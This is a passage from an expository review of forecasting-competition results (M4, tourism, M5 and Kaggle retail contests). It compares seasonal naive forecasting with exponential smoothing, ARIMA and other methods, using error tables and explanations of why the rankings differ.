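| Comb | 12.6 | 1.66 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.56 |
| Theta | 12.3 | 1.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| ETS | 12.7 | 1.68 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| ARIMA | 12.7 | 1.67 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

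Over all 100,000 series, seasonal naive came last of these ten methods, behind the plain naive forecast. Its overall score understates how far it trailed on the monthly and quarterly series, because seasonal naive ties with Naive2 on more than a quarter of the collection. On monthly data ETS had a MASE of 0.95, 25% lower than seasonal naive's 1.26. On quarterly data the scores were 1.16 and 1.60, a difference of 28%. On the series with m = 1, seasonal naive repeats the last value and the smoothing is non-seasonal. ETS had an OWA of 0.90 on the yearly series, 0.93 on the weekly and 1.00 on the daily.

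Löning and Király (2020), in *Forecasting with sktime*, reran most of these benchmarks on all the series. Their scores for the three naive methods matched the published ones exactly, and their sMAPE scores for the smoothing methods were within about 4% at every frequency. They report an overall OWA of 1.105 for seasonal naive rather than 1.078, apparently because they averaged the OWAs of the six frequencies, weighted by the number of series, instead of averaging the errors first.

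The original computing times listed for the whole collection were 0.3 minutes for seasonal naive, 33 minutes for Comb and about 50 hours for ARIMA. Comb's gain over seasonal naive on monthly and quarterly data therefore took about 0.02 seconds of extra computing per series.

### Why seasonal naive trails Naive2 on monthly and quarterly data

Naive2 is hardly more sophisticated than seasonal naive, since both build each forecast on one recent observation, but the observation Naive2 uses is usually newer. If monthly data end in December 2025, seasonal naive forecasts January 2026 from January 2025, while Naive2 uses December 2025 and adjusts it for the season. For June 2027, seasonal naive uses June 2025, and Naive2 still uses December 2025. Over M4's 18-month horizon, the observation is on average 16 months older than the date being forecast for seasonal naive and 9.5 months older for Naive2.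 Over the eight-quarter horizon of the quarterly series, the averages are 6 and 4.5 quarters.

That age matters because the level of a typical M4 series moves a lot and does not return to where it was. Castle and colleagues regressed the logarithm of each value on the logarithm of the previous one and found coefficients clustered near 1 at every frequency, as in a random walk. If the seasonal pattern is fixed and the level is a random walk with no other noise, the typical error grows with the square root of the observation's age. Seasonal naive's mean absolute error should then be 34% higher than Naive2's on monthly data and 18% higher on quarterly data. In M4, its MASE was 19% and 17% higher, respectively.

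The gap is probably smaller on monthly data because of temporary noise. Each method copies the noise in one old observation into its forecast, which makes the methods' errors more alike. If the variance of the noise is ten times the variance of the monthly changes in the level, the predicted gap falls from 34% to 11%.

Growth adds to seasonal naive's disadvantage. If a monthly series grows by c a year, seasonal naive forecasts are too low by an average of 1.33c over the 18-month horizon, compared with 0.79c for Naive2.

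Naive2 performed better even though its seasonal adjustment is crude. Castle and colleagues point out that the M4 program's test for seasonality assumes no strong correlation at shorter lags, which is wrong for most M4 series, so it finds seasonality too often. When they applied the test to changes in the logarithm of each series, fewer series appeared seasonal. A false positive usually does little harm, because the estimated seasonal factors for a series without seasonality are close to 1.

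Smoothing replaces Naive2's last seasonally adjusted value with an average of recent ones, which lowered OWA by about 5% on monthly data. Adding a damped trend lowered it by another 3%. Holt's undamped trend was riskier, with a MASE 5% lower than Naive2's on monthly data but an sMAPE 3% higher.

### The hourly series

On hourly data the order is reversed. Seasonal naive had an OWA of 0.63, well ahead of ETS at 0.85 and every other smoothing benchmark. Its MASE was 1.19, while ETS had a MASE of 1.82, which is 53% higher. Only ARIMA did better than seasonal naive among the benchmarks in the table.

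The daily pattern in these series probably changes from day to day. If it were fixed and only the level wandered, a forecast based on the latest hour should have won easily. Castle and colleagues treat the hourly series as having a weekly cycle of 168 hours as well as a daily one. Naive2 and Comb use a single daily pattern averaged over the whole history, which mixes weekdays with weekends. Seasonal naive copies the pattern of the latest day, which is often the same kind of day as the next two. ETS can adapt its pattern over time, but it also has only a 24-hour cycle.

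Extrapolating trends increased the errors most. Holt's method projects the latest hourly trend 48 steps ahead, and its MASE was 9.3, compared with 2.4 for simple smoothing. Its errors also raised Comb's OWA to 1.56. Damping the trend reduced the OWA of Holt's method from 2.74 to 1.14.

The same method name can also refer to different procedures. *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021) reports an sMAPE of 42.95 for simple smoothing on the M4 hourly series, while the organisers' version scored 18.1. The archive's figure is almost the same as the plain naive forecast's 43.0, which suggests that its version produced flat forecasts without seasonal adjustment.

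Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won M4 with a method that combined exponential smoothing equations for each series with a neural network trained across many series. Its OWA was 0.84 on monthly, 0.85 on quarterly and 0.44 on hourly data.

### A 2026 rescoring of long monthly series

Ebrahim and El-Kotory also used M4 data to test the methods from their simulations. They drew 1,000 series at random from the 32,581 monthly series with at least ten years of training data and forecast the official 18-month test period.

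| | sMAPE | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 10.39 | 1.306 | 1.161 |
| Naive2 | 9.22 | 1.092 | 1.000 |
| Theta | 8.59 | 1.006 | 0.926 |
| Comb | 8.50 | 0.982 | 0.911 |
| AutoETS | 8.45 | 0.966 | 0.900 |
| AutoARIMA | 8.50 | 0.939 | 0.891 |
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 8.16 | 0.929 | 0.868 |
| TimesFM-3 (pretrained model) | 8.05 | 0.929 | 0.862 |
| Best M4 entry on this sample | 7.82 | 0.889 | 0.831 |

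On this sample, AutoETS's MASE was 26% lower than seasonal naive's, close to the 25% for ETS on all 48,000 monthly series in 2018. The leading M4 entries' OWAs on the sample differ from their published monthly OWAs by up to 0.03, so the gap between AutoETS and AutoARIMA is too small to mean much. The gap between either of them and seasonal naive is about nine times that size.

The result held when the study forecast most series from three starting dates a year apart. Averaged over those dates, AutoETS had a MASE of 0.951, again 26% lower than seasonal naive's 1.280.

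Both methods' 80% prediction intervals contained about 78% of the actual values, but AutoETS had a better interval score, at 4.98 compared with 6.56 for seasonal naive (lower is better). Seasonal naive's intervals must be wider to cover its larger errors.

These series had a median training history of 281 months, compared with 202 for all M4 monthly series, and the sample leaves out the shortest third of them. Long histories should favour methods that estimate parameters, so the study also forecast the same test period from shortened histories.

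### Two years of history, again

The next table gives each method's MASE using only the most recent part of the training data. The denominator is always calculated from the full history, so the columns are comparable. Seasonal naive's score is the same in every column because it uses only the last twelve months.

| Months of history used | 24 | 48 | 96 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |
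| Theta | 1.150 | 1.011 | 1.003 | 1.006 |
| AutoETS | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.966 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Average of the three | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |

With 24 months of history, AutoETS still had a 14% lower error than seasonal naive. In the simulation with two years of data, its error was 2.7 times that of seasonal naive. Ebrahim and El-Kotory think these figures repeat the simulated result, because pretrained models again beat the classical methods when the history is short. That is true of TimesFM-3, but seasonal naive comes last here, even though it matched or beat TimesFM-3 in the two-year simulations.

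Trend is the most likely explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the study measured a median trend strength of 0.87 for the M4 series and 0.63 for the simulated ones. Suppose a series grows by 10 units a year, with a mild seasonal wave of 2 units either side of its level. Over an 18-month forecast, seasonal naive falls short by 10 in the first year and by 20 in the next six months, an average of 13.3. A flat line at the current level misses by only about 8 on average, even though it ignores the seasonal pattern. In the simulated smoothing process, the seasonal pattern was large relative to the growth. Missing the pattern alone gave the flat line an average error of about 6.4 over the 12-month forecast, while growth initially made seasonal naive miss by only 2.4.

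Even when AutoETS has to leave out seasonality, it can do better than a flat forecast, because two years of data may be enough for it to include a trend. With 24 observations, moving from simple smoothing to Holt's method raises the AICc penalty by only about 6 points, far less than adding a monthly seasonal pattern does.

AutoARIMA and Theta also beat seasonal naive with 24 months of data, so the result is not peculiar to AutoETS. But the study did not report which models AutoETS chose for the shortened series, or group the series by trend or seasonal strength. Strongly seasonal series with little growth could still behave as the simulated ones did, and an average over 1,000 mixed series would hide this.

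Extending the history from two years to four reduced AutoETS's error by 12%, and extending it from four years to the full history reduced it by another 3%. Much of the first gain probably came from AutoETS being able to fit a seasonal pattern at all.

### US economic series in 2025 and 2026

The same study tested the methods on newer data from FRED-MD, a monthly database of US economic indicators. Of its 126 series, 101 had complete data from 1990 to June 2026. Each method forecast January 2025 to June 2026 from the preceding 240 months.

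| | Mean MASE | Median MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 0.896 | 0.664 |
| Theta | 0.602 | 0.479 |
| AutoETS | 0.572 | 0.455 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.540 | 0.411 |

AutoETS's mean error was 36% lower than seasonal naive's, a larger reduction than on M4. In the study's statistical test, seasonal naive was the only method whose average rank was clearly worse than the best method's.

The FRED-MD data is a good test of whether the methods work on recent data, but it is a poor test of seasonal forecasting because statistical agencies publish most of the series with the seasonal pattern already removed. Copying last year's value then carries an old level forward without capturing any seasonal pattern, so seasonal naive could be expected to do worse than exponential smoothing. Both methods score well below 1 partly because the denominator covers twenty years that include the 2008 recession and the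 pandemic.

### How well the M series represent real forecasting problems

Many businesses forecast demand for individual products by the day or the week. This demand is often intermittent, with periods of no sales between occasional orders. Writing as a practitioner in *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, Brundage (2019) called M4 a huge success but saw differences between it and the problems practitioners face. *On the M4.0 forecasting competition*, another commentary, lists intermittence among its themes.

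The composition of the data supports the criticism. Weekly, daily and hourly series together make up 5% of M4, and hourly series alone make up 0.4%. Castle and colleagues note that every observation in M3 and M4 is positive, so neither collection includes products with periods of no sales. The organisers also removed the names and dates of the M4 series, so entrants could not tell whether an hourly series ended on a Friday or a Sunday, which most businesses would know about their own data.

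The organisers had added the weekly, daily and hourly series to M4 in response to complaints about its predecessors. They drew the 100,000 series at random from a database of 900,000, and Agathangelou and colleagues say the aim was to represent the real world as closely as possible. *Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality?* is a paper on this question by Spiliotis, Kouloumos and colleagues, including Makridakis. The next competition, M5, used daily retail sales with many zeros.

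Random sampling only partly answers the objection, because it makes M4 resemble the database, not necessarily the series that businesses forecast. The database resembles those series only if its compilers collected each type in the same proportions. It probably over-represents series that are easy to collect, such as published monthly statistics, relative to a retailer's private sales records.

M4's overall ranking counts each series once, so the 48,000 monthly series outweigh the 414 hourly ones by more than a hundred to one. If the quarterly, monthly and hourly OWAs counted equally, seasonal naive would average 0.98, ahead of the damped trend at 0.99, Naive2 at 1.00 and Comb at 1.12, but still behind ETS at 0.89. Seasonal naive's poor overall score in M4 is therefore of little relevance to a company that forecasts mostly hourly data, but it matters to one that forecasts monthly economic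 or financial series.

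## Tourism competitions and strongly seasonal data

Tourism has a strong yearly pattern because of holidays, school terms and the weather, so seasonal naive forecasting, which repeats last year's values, ought to suit tourism data. *The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011) compared methods on 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly series from tourism bodies and academics. The forecasts ran 24 months, eight quarters or four years ahead. Unlike the M competitions, it included models with explanatory variables, such as economic growth in the countries that visitors come from. Those models were less accurate than methods that used only a series' own past values.

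*N-BEATS* (2019), a paper on a neural network for forecasting, reprints the competition's mean absolute percentage errors (MAPE), which express each error as a percentage of the actual value. The MASE figures in the table come from a later re-run in Tcomp, an R package that contains the competition's data.

| | Yearly MAPE | Quarterly MAPE | Monthly MAPE | Quarterly MASE | Monthly MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
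| Seasonal naive | 23.61 | 16.46 | 22.56 | 1.70 | 1.63 |
| Theta | 23.45 | 16.15 | 22.11 | 1.66 | 1.65 |
| ETS | 27.68 | 16.05 | 21.15 | 1.59 | 1.54 |
| ARIMA | 28.03 | 16.23 | 21.13 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Damped trend | 28.15 | 15.56 | 23.47 | | |
| Forecast Pro | 26.36 | 15.72 | 19.91 | | |

On the published MAPE, Forecast Pro, ETS, ARIMA and Theta all beat seasonal naive on both quarterly and monthly data, though Theta by only 2%. The damped trend had the lowest quarterly error and the highest monthly error. The newer version of ARIMA in Tcomp had a monthly MAPE of 26.13, so ARIMA's lead depends on the software. ETS stayed ahead of seasonal naive at both frequencies and on both measures. *Forecasting with time series imaging* (2019) recalculated the scores separately and also found ETS's MASE about 6% below seasonal naive's on both quarterly and monthly data. In M4, the reduction was at least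 25%.

Better methods also beat seasonal naive by only modest margins. *Winning methods for forecasting tourism time series* (Baker and Howard, 2011) describes the overall winner of a later online contest on the same series. This entry had the lowest MASE on the yearly series and the second lowest on the seasonal ones. Its MAPE was 8% below seasonal naive's on quarterly data and 11% below on monthly data. The neural network in *N-BEATS* later widened these margins to 11% and 15%. By comparison, the M4 winner's OWA on monthly series was 27% below seasonal naive's.

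Athanasopoulos and colleagues concluded that naive forecasts are hard to beat on the yearly data, where the naive rule repeats the last value, though people sometimes cite the competition as proof of this more generally. ETS had a 17% higher MAPE than the naive rule, and only Theta beat the rule, slightly. The typical yearly series had 27 observations, including the four held out for testing, which is few for estimating a trend. For seasonal data, they reported that three automatic methods gave accurate forecasts, and that two of the three had prediction intervals with roughly the right coverage.

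### One and two full years ahead

In 2016, Peter Ellis, who had worked on New Zealand's official tourism forecasts, reran the competition's quarterly series in Free Range Stats' *Tourism competition data*. He compared seasonal naive, ETS, ARIMA, Theta and an average of ETS and ARIMA at two, four, six and eight quarters ahead. He found seasonal naive hard to beat, especially at four and eight quarters. The average of ETS and ARIMA did better than either alone.

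The fuller results in Tcomp show the pattern by horizon. The last two rows give the theoretical predictions for a fixed seasonal pattern on a wandering level. In that case, seasonal naive should lose most to exponential smoothing one quarter ahead and almost nothing exactly one or two seasonal cycles ahead.

| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive, MASE | 1.41 | 1.53 | 1.30 | 1.27 | 2.22 | 1.93 |
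| ETS, MASE | 1.24 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 1.36 | 1.92 | 1.99 |
| Theta, MASE | 1.58 | 1.53 | 1.30 | 1.34 | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| Seasonal naive ÷ ETS | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Predicted ratio to the best forecast, no noise | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Predicted ratio, noise variance equal to the step variance | 1.51 | 1.29 | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.02 |

ETS's advantage shrinks through the first year, disappears at four quarters, returns at six and disappears again at eight. Ellis named Theta the winner from four quarters on, but in these figures seasonal naive is ahead of Theta at four quarters and very slightly behind at eight.

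The sizes fit the theory less well. The best forecast should never lose to seasonal naive, so ETS's 7% loss at four quarters must have another cause, perhaps a poorly estimated trend or a badly chosen model. Seasonal naive's own error should also be the same at all four horizons of the first year if the level wanders, but it fell from 1.53 at two quarters to 1.27 at four. If many of the series end in the same quarter, each horizon mostly tests one season, and part of the good result at four quarters may be due to that season being easy to forecast.

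Comparing the error in the first and second years is a cleaner test because each year contains all four seasons. Seasonal naive's average MASE was 1.38 over the first four quarters and, by subtraction, 2.02 over the next four, a rise of 46%. The rise would be 41% if the level wandered without noise, 100% if the series only grew steadily, and zero if the series had a fixed pattern with independent noise. On the monthly series the rise was 25%, which suggests more temporary noise.

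The monthly series fit the theory less well at short horizons. One month ahead, seasonal naive's MASE was only 3% above that of ETS (1.29 against 1.25), while the wandering-level calculation predicts a gap of 53% even when the noise variance is ten times the step variance. Something besides the level must therefore account for much of the error. A seasonal pattern that changes from year to year would explain this, because last month's observation then gives little information about this month's seasonal term. Twelve months ahead, seasonal naive was slightly more accurate than ETS on MASE (1.16 against 1.20) and slightly less accurate on MAPE.

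Song, Smeral and colleagues (2008), in *Tourism Forecasting*, had already found a similar effect of horizon on different data. They forecast quarterly spending by foreign visitors in 25 destinations, using seasonal naive, seasonal ARIMA and five econometric models. A regression whose coefficients change over time was best at short horizons, and seasonal naive was best at longer horizons, up to two years ahead. The study did not test exponential smoothing. Its test period of eight quarters also allows only one eight-quarter forecast per destination, so the long-horizon result is based on 25 outcomes from the same quarter.

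### Why the gap is smaller than in M3 and M4

The accuracy a method loses by ignoring the season is one indication of how seasonal a collection is. The table compares the sMAPE of the unadjusted simple smoothing in *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* with that of ETS. It also gives the share of series that *N-BEATS* classes as erratic, meaning their standard deviation is large relative to their mean.

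| | Simple smoothing, no season | ETS | Ratio | Erratic series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism, quarterly | 27.4 | 15.1 | 1.82 | 39% |
| Tourism, monthly | 36.4 | 19.0 | 1.91 | 51% |
| M3, quarterly | 10.9 | 9.7 | 1.13 | 1% |
| M3, monthly | 16.2 | 14.1 | 1.15 | 2% |
| M4, quarterly | 11.1 | 10.3 | 1.08 | 11% |

Ignoring the season nearly doubles the error on tourism data and adds 8–15% on the M series. ETS may also gain a little from its trend, but that can hardly explain a difference this large. The median errors have nearly the same ratios, so the result does not come from a few extreme series.

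Strong seasonality explains why seasonal naive beats a flat forecast, but not why it comes close to ETS. If the seasonal pattern never changes, both methods reproduce it, and its size affects neither error. The gap narrows only if the pattern changes in ways that neither method can predict, and these changes can be larger when the pattern is large. Suppose August brings twice as many visitors as an average month. A 10% change in the August factor then shifts the total by a fifth of an average month's visitors, and neither method predicts the shift. Easter has a similar effect every few years, when it moves between March and April.

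The evidence on how trend affects the comparison is indirect. In M4, where trends are strong, growth and a wandering level put seasonal naive far behind. A damped trend gave one of the best monthly scores there but the worst of the six methods on monthly tourism data, so projecting growth seems to have helped less on the tourism data. The high share of erratic series doesn't isolate the effect of trend, since seasonal swings, growth and noise all raise a series' standard deviation. The median monthly series has 330 observations and the median quarterly one 110, including the test periods, so short histories don't explain the small gap.

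### Forecasting the recovery from the pandemic

Between 2020 and the end of 2022, travel from mainland China nearly stopped. In 2023 the journal *Annals of Tourism Research* and the International Institute of Forecasters held a second competition, this time on the recovery. A smaller round in 2021 had involved three teams. According to the institute's *Tourism Forecasting Competition amid COVID-19 Round II*, the organisers supplied Chinese arrivals in 20 destinations up to February 2023 and asked for forecasts for August 2023 to July 2024. Teams could use any public data available before the deadline of 31 July 2023. Each team submitted forecasts for three scenarios, and the organisers scored it on the most accurate set, but they did not give the baselines this allowance.

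Li and Ruan (2026), in *Recovery-Informed Forecasting Strategy Enhancement*, describe the entry that won the point forecast contest and list the organisers' baselines. They also tested standard methods on data from 2018 and 2019, before the break, after training them on earlier data. The two columns use different training data, so the useful comparisons are within each column.

| Mean MASE over 20 destinations | 2018–2019 | August 2023 – July 2024 |
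|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.46 | 3.18 |
| Plain naive | | 2.49 |
| ETS | 0.95 | 2.82 |
| ARIMA | 1.22 | 2.42 |
| Winning entry | | 2.15 |

Before the pandemic, ETS's error was 35% lower than seasonal naive's, a much larger gap than in the 2011 competition. Growth in Chinese travel is a likely reason, since the forecasts ran two years ahead. But ETS's root mean squared error, which is measured in visitors and so gives the biggest destinations the most weight, was 13% higher than seasonal naive's.

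*Forecasting Chinese Outbound Tourism Recovery*, a paper by another team, confirms that seasonal naive was the worst of the four baselines after the break. It did badly because ten of the twelve months it copied came from before China lifted its travel restrictions. The data ended in February 2023, so the forecasts for August to December 2023 repeat the same months of 2022, and those for March to July 2024 repeat March to July 2022. The plain naive forecast, which repeats the post-reopening value from February 2023 throughout, beat seasonal naive in every destination except Hawaii.

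In Hawaii, by contrast, seasonal naive had the lowest MASE of any method, 0.21, while the winning entry scored 4.79. Few Chinese visitors had returned, so repeating the figures from the closed-border year gave a nearly accurate forecast. In Taiwan, where mainland China still barred individual travel, seasonal naive scored 0.46 and the winning entry 7.85.

### How fast smoothing adapts

After a permanent jump in the series, exponential smoothing moves its level estimate a fraction 1 − (1−α)^n of the way to the new level in n observations, if the seasonal pattern stays fixed. With seasonal naive, n months of new data correct n of the next twelve forecasts. The table shows how much of the jump each method includes in its average forecast for the coming year.

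| Months of data since the jump | Seasonal naive | Smoothing, α = 0.1 | Smoothing, α = 0.3 | Smoothing, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 17% | 19% | 51% | 91% |
| 6 | 50% | 47% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 100% | 72% | 99% | 100% |

Smoothing with a small α adapts barely faster than seasonal naive at first, and more slowly after six months. However, fitting α to data that contain a collapse is likely to produce a high value. The competition scores support this. In Chile, Indonesia and Taiwan, ETS and the plain naive forecast had the same MASE to four decimal places, and in Thailand they differed by 0.0001. The fitted ETS models almost certainly had α near 1 and no seasonal pattern, so they adapted fully to the latest month but did not adjust for the time of year.

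Overall, ETS beat seasonal naive in 17 of the 20 destinations, but by an average of only 11%. Adapting quickly helped little because travel kept recovering after February 2023, so a level that was right in February was too low by the following summer. Projecting the rebound was also risky. In Hong Kong, ETS had a MASE of 7.17, compared with 4.91 for seasonal naive. Most of seasonal naive's forecasts there were copies of very low values, so ETS most likely did much worse by overshooting, extending the first surge of visitors as a trend.

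Song, Li and Wu (2026), in *A review of the second tourism forecasting competition for post-pandemic recovery*, report that 24 teams took part, that combined forecasts generally beat single models, and that explanatory indicators improved accuracy. The finding on explanatory indicators is the opposite of the 2011 result. In ordinary years, a series' past values already contain most of the information such indicators could add, but in early 2023 they contained almost no information about how quickly flights and visas would return.

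The winning entry, by Li and Ruan, used such information to estimate the level separately from the season. They took the seasonal pattern from the years before 2020, set the starting level from internet searches and flight numbers, and set the end point by forecasting from pre-pandemic data and scaling the result down for each destination. Seasonal naive cannot separate the two, because the value it copies contains both last year's level and last year's season. The scaling depended on judgement. When Li and Ruan left it out, in effect assuming a full return to the pre-pandemic path by July 2024, the average MASE rose to 3.68, which was worse than copying the year of closed borders.

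## Retail and web traffic competitions

Many products in a shop sell nothing on most days, and a promotion or public holiday can change sales far more than the usual weekly pattern does. The M4 series contained no zeros and came without dates or information about events. Retail competitions therefore test seasonal naive and exponential smoothing under different conditions from M4.

### Daily sales at Walmart

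The fifth M competition, M5, ran from March to June 2020 on Kaggle, an online platform for data science contests. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports the results. Entrants had more than five years of daily unit sales for 3,049 Walmart products in ten US stores and forecast the next 28 days. The organisers scored forecasts for the 30,490 product-store series and for their sums at eleven higher levels, such as departments, stores and states.

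For each series, they calculated a root mean squared scaled error:

RMSSE = √(mean squared forecast error / mean squared day-to-day change in the training data).

The M5 retail competition used squared errors because many products sold nothing on many days. If a product sells one unit on three days in ten and none on the others, a forecast of zero every day has the smallest mean absolute error, but a shop that ordered stock on that basis would have empty shelves. The mean squared error is smallest when the forecast is the average, 0.3 units a day.

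The overall score weights each series by its recent dollar sales and gives all twelve levels equal weight, so the single series for total sales counts as much as the 30,490 product-store series combined.

| Weighted RMSSE | Overall | Total sales | By store | By store and department | By product and store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain naive | 1.752 | 1.967 | 1.880 | 1.764 | 1.253 |
| Seasonal naive (m = 7) | 0.847 | 0.560 | 0.718 | 0.888 | 1.176 |
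| Simple smoothing, no season | 0.969 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.994 | 0.932 |
| Croston's method | 0.957 | 0.900 | 0.923 | 0.983 | 0.926 |
| Top-down smoothing | 0.720 | 0.470 | 0.664 | 0.801 | 0.915 |
| Top-down smoothing with events | 0.679 | 0.350 | 0.627 | 0.779 | 0.917 |
| Bottom-up smoothing | 0.671 | 0.426 | 0.580 | 0.728 | 0.915 |
| Winning entry | 0.520 | 0.199 | 0.400 | 0.573 | 0.884 |

Seasonal naive repeats the last week of the training data four times. Its overall error was less than half that of plain naive, which did badly partly because it forecast the last day's sales for every day, and that day was a Sunday. The error of bottom-up smoothing was 21% lower than that of seasonal naive overall, and 17% to 24% lower at each of the twelve levels.

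Of the 5,507 teams, 48.4% beat the plain naive forecast, 35.8% beat seasonal naive and only 7.5% beat bottom-up exponential smoothing. Some teams did not choose their best submission for the final scoring. If every team had done so, 48.8% would have beaten seasonal naive and 12.2% would have beaten bottom-up exponential smoothing.

### Why adding up product forecasts worked

For bottom-up smoothing, the organisers' program chose an exponential smoothing model for each product-store series. The organisers then added up the series forecasts to get forecasts for every department, store and state. For top-down smoothing, they forecast total sales with one model and divided that forecast among the product-store series according to each one's share of sales over the last 28 days.

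Summing sales across products makes a shared weekly pattern easier to detect because independent noise partly cancels. Suppose each product sells half a unit more than usual on Saturdays, and its daily noise has a standard deviation of two units. For one product, the Saturday effect is a quarter of the size of the noise. When the sales of 400 such products are summed, the effect is 200 units and the noise is 40. In M5, moving from simple smoothing to the automatically chosen models cut the error by 2% at product-store level and by 54% for total sales.

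The program must still detect the weekly pattern in noisy product data. Daily data make this easier, because five years contain more than 270 weekly cycles. With that much history, a seasonal model has a lower AICc than simple smoothing if it reduces squared errors by about 0.7%. With a few years of monthly data, the reduction would have to be much larger.

Bottom-up forecasting worked less well with ARIMA. Bottom-up ARIMA scored 0.829 on total sales, close to the 0.921 of non-seasonal smoothing, while a single ARIMA model fitted to total sales scored 0.615. The automatic procedure probably left the weekly pattern out of many product models.

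Top-down smoothing gives every product the same weekly shape, so it misses differences between categories such as food and hobby goods. Bottom-up smoothing did better at department level, scoring 0.557 compared with 0.640 for top-down. It also did better on total sales, where the shares used to split the top-down forecast make no difference. This may be because errors in thousands of separate models partly cancel, but total sales are one series over one 28-day period, so the difference could be chance.

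### Products that seldom sell

Croston's 1972 method, the standard one for intermittent demand, separately smooths the size of non-zero sales and the interval between them, then divides the size by the interval. Like simple exponential smoothing, it produces a flat forecast. On the product-store series, both methods had errors 21% lower than seasonal naive's, even though they ignore the day of the week. In theory, this is expected when the seasonal pattern is weak relative to the noise. Seasonal naive beat both methods at every level from departments within stores upwards.

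The organisers also ranked their 24 benchmarks on each series and averaged the ranks without weights. Seasonal naive came last, behind even plain naive. Frequent zeros could explain this. Suppose a product sells one unit on a random tenth of days. Both naive methods then have an expected squared error of 0.18, twice that of a constant forecast of 0.1. Plain naive usually forecasts zero throughout, because the last day usually had no sales. Seasonal naive repeats the last week, which contains at least one sale about half the time. Plain naive therefore has the smaller expected error on 42% of such series and the larger on about 10%, with ties on the rest. In that 10%, its error is much larger because it forecasts a sale every day.

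### Copied noise and missing event information

Seasonal naive copies old noise and cannot use the dates of coming events. The M5 organisers ran an extra benchmark, top-down smoothing with event information, which helps separate these weaknesses when compared with the version without it. The added variables were whether the day had a special event, such as Memorial Day, and how many of the three states allowed purchases with federal food benefits (SNAP) that day. Families receive these benefits on about ten days of each month, which fall on different weekdays, so copying last week's sales puts the extra spending on the wrong days.

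For total sales, top-down exponential smoothing reduced seasonal naive's error by 16%, and adding events reduced the remaining error by 26%. For single products in single stores, smoothing reduced the error by 22%, and adding events did not help. Noise makes up most of the error for a single product, but much of it cancels in the total, so the effect of events is easier to see there.

The organisers may have understated the value of events for individual products. They modelled the effect of events on total sales and spread it across products in fixed shares, so a barbecue and a box of crayons got the same percentage boost on Memorial Day. Modelling each product's response separately might have produced better forecasts.

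The winning entry averaged forecasts from decision-tree models that were trained on many products at once and used prices and events as well as past sales. Its error was 53% lower than that of bottom-up exponential smoothing for total sales, but only 3% lower for individual products in individual stores. Much of the variation in a single product's daily sales is probably unpredictable.

### Six earlier Kaggle competitions

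Bojer and Meldgaard (2021), in *Kaggle forecasting competitions*, reviewed six contests that companies and other organisations ran on the platform before M5. They calculated plain naive and seasonal naive forecasts for each and compared the better of the two with the leading entries. The relative errors below come from an earlier version of the review, *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (2020). Each contest used its own error measure, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

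| Competition | What entrants forecast | Longest horizon | Better baseline | Winner's relative error | 50th place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart (2014) | Weekly sales by store and department | 39 weeks | Seasonal naive | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Walmart, stormy weather (2015) | Daily sales by product and store | 7 days | Seasonal naive | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Rossmann (2015) | Daily sales by store | 48 days | Seasonal naive | 0.26 | 0.29 |
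| Wikipedia (2017) | Daily page views | 42 days | Plain naive | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Corporación Favorita (2018) | Daily sales by product and store | 16 days | Seasonal naive | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Recruit (2018) | Daily restaurant visits | 39 days | Seasonal naive | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Seasonal naive was the better baseline in five of the six competitions. Bojer and Meldgaard left exponential smoothing out of their review because all six datasets had missing values, which smoothing would have required filling in first. The review therefore cannot show whether smoothing would have beaten seasonal naive, but some individual entries used smoothing or a similar method and provide limited evidence.

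### Promotions

The largest gap between the winning entry and seasonal naive was in the competition for Rossmann, a German drugstore chain, where the winner's error was 74% lower. Entrants knew the dates of promotions and holidays in the forecast period, and Bojer and Meldgaard think this information explains much of the improvement.

Smoothing alone cannot predict promotions. Suppose a store sells 100 units in an ordinary week and 140 in a promotion week, and each week is equally likely to be either, regardless of the week before. Seasonal naive repeats the previous week's sales, so it is right half the time and wrong by 40 the other half, for an RMSE of about 28. Exponential smoothing with small weights forecasts about 120 every week, for an RMSE of about 20. It avoids copying one week's promotion into the next forecast, but it is still wrong by about 20 every week, so its mean absolute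 error is about the same as seasonal naive's. A forecaster with the promotion calendar could predict every week correctly.

One simple Rossmann benchmark forecast the median of a store's past sales for the same weekday, year and promotion status. The winner beat it by 31%, which implies that the benchmark's error was only about a third of seasonal naive's. When a seasonal pattern is fixed, averaging out noise can cut seasonal naive's RMSE by at most 29%, so most of the benchmark's improvement probably came from separating promotion days from ordinary ones. The comparison is imprecise because the contest scored percentage errors, and days when stores were closed may also have hurt seasonal naive.

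The best entry built on conventional methods finished 26th. It produced smoothing and ARIMA forecasts for each store, then used a decision-tree model to correct them for events, weekdays and weather. The winner beat it by 11%. Smoothing can therefore be a useful part of a retail forecast if another model accounts for events.

In the competition to forecast sales at Corporación Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocery chain, the winner's error was 60% lower than that of seasonal naive forecasting. The seasonal naive method copies noise from past sales, which included zeros in nearly all of the series, and ignores promotion dates, which entrants had. Both could have contributed to the gap. The winner used at most five months of history, less than one yearly cycle. For a 16-day horizon, recent sales were evidently more useful than sales on the same dates a year earlier.

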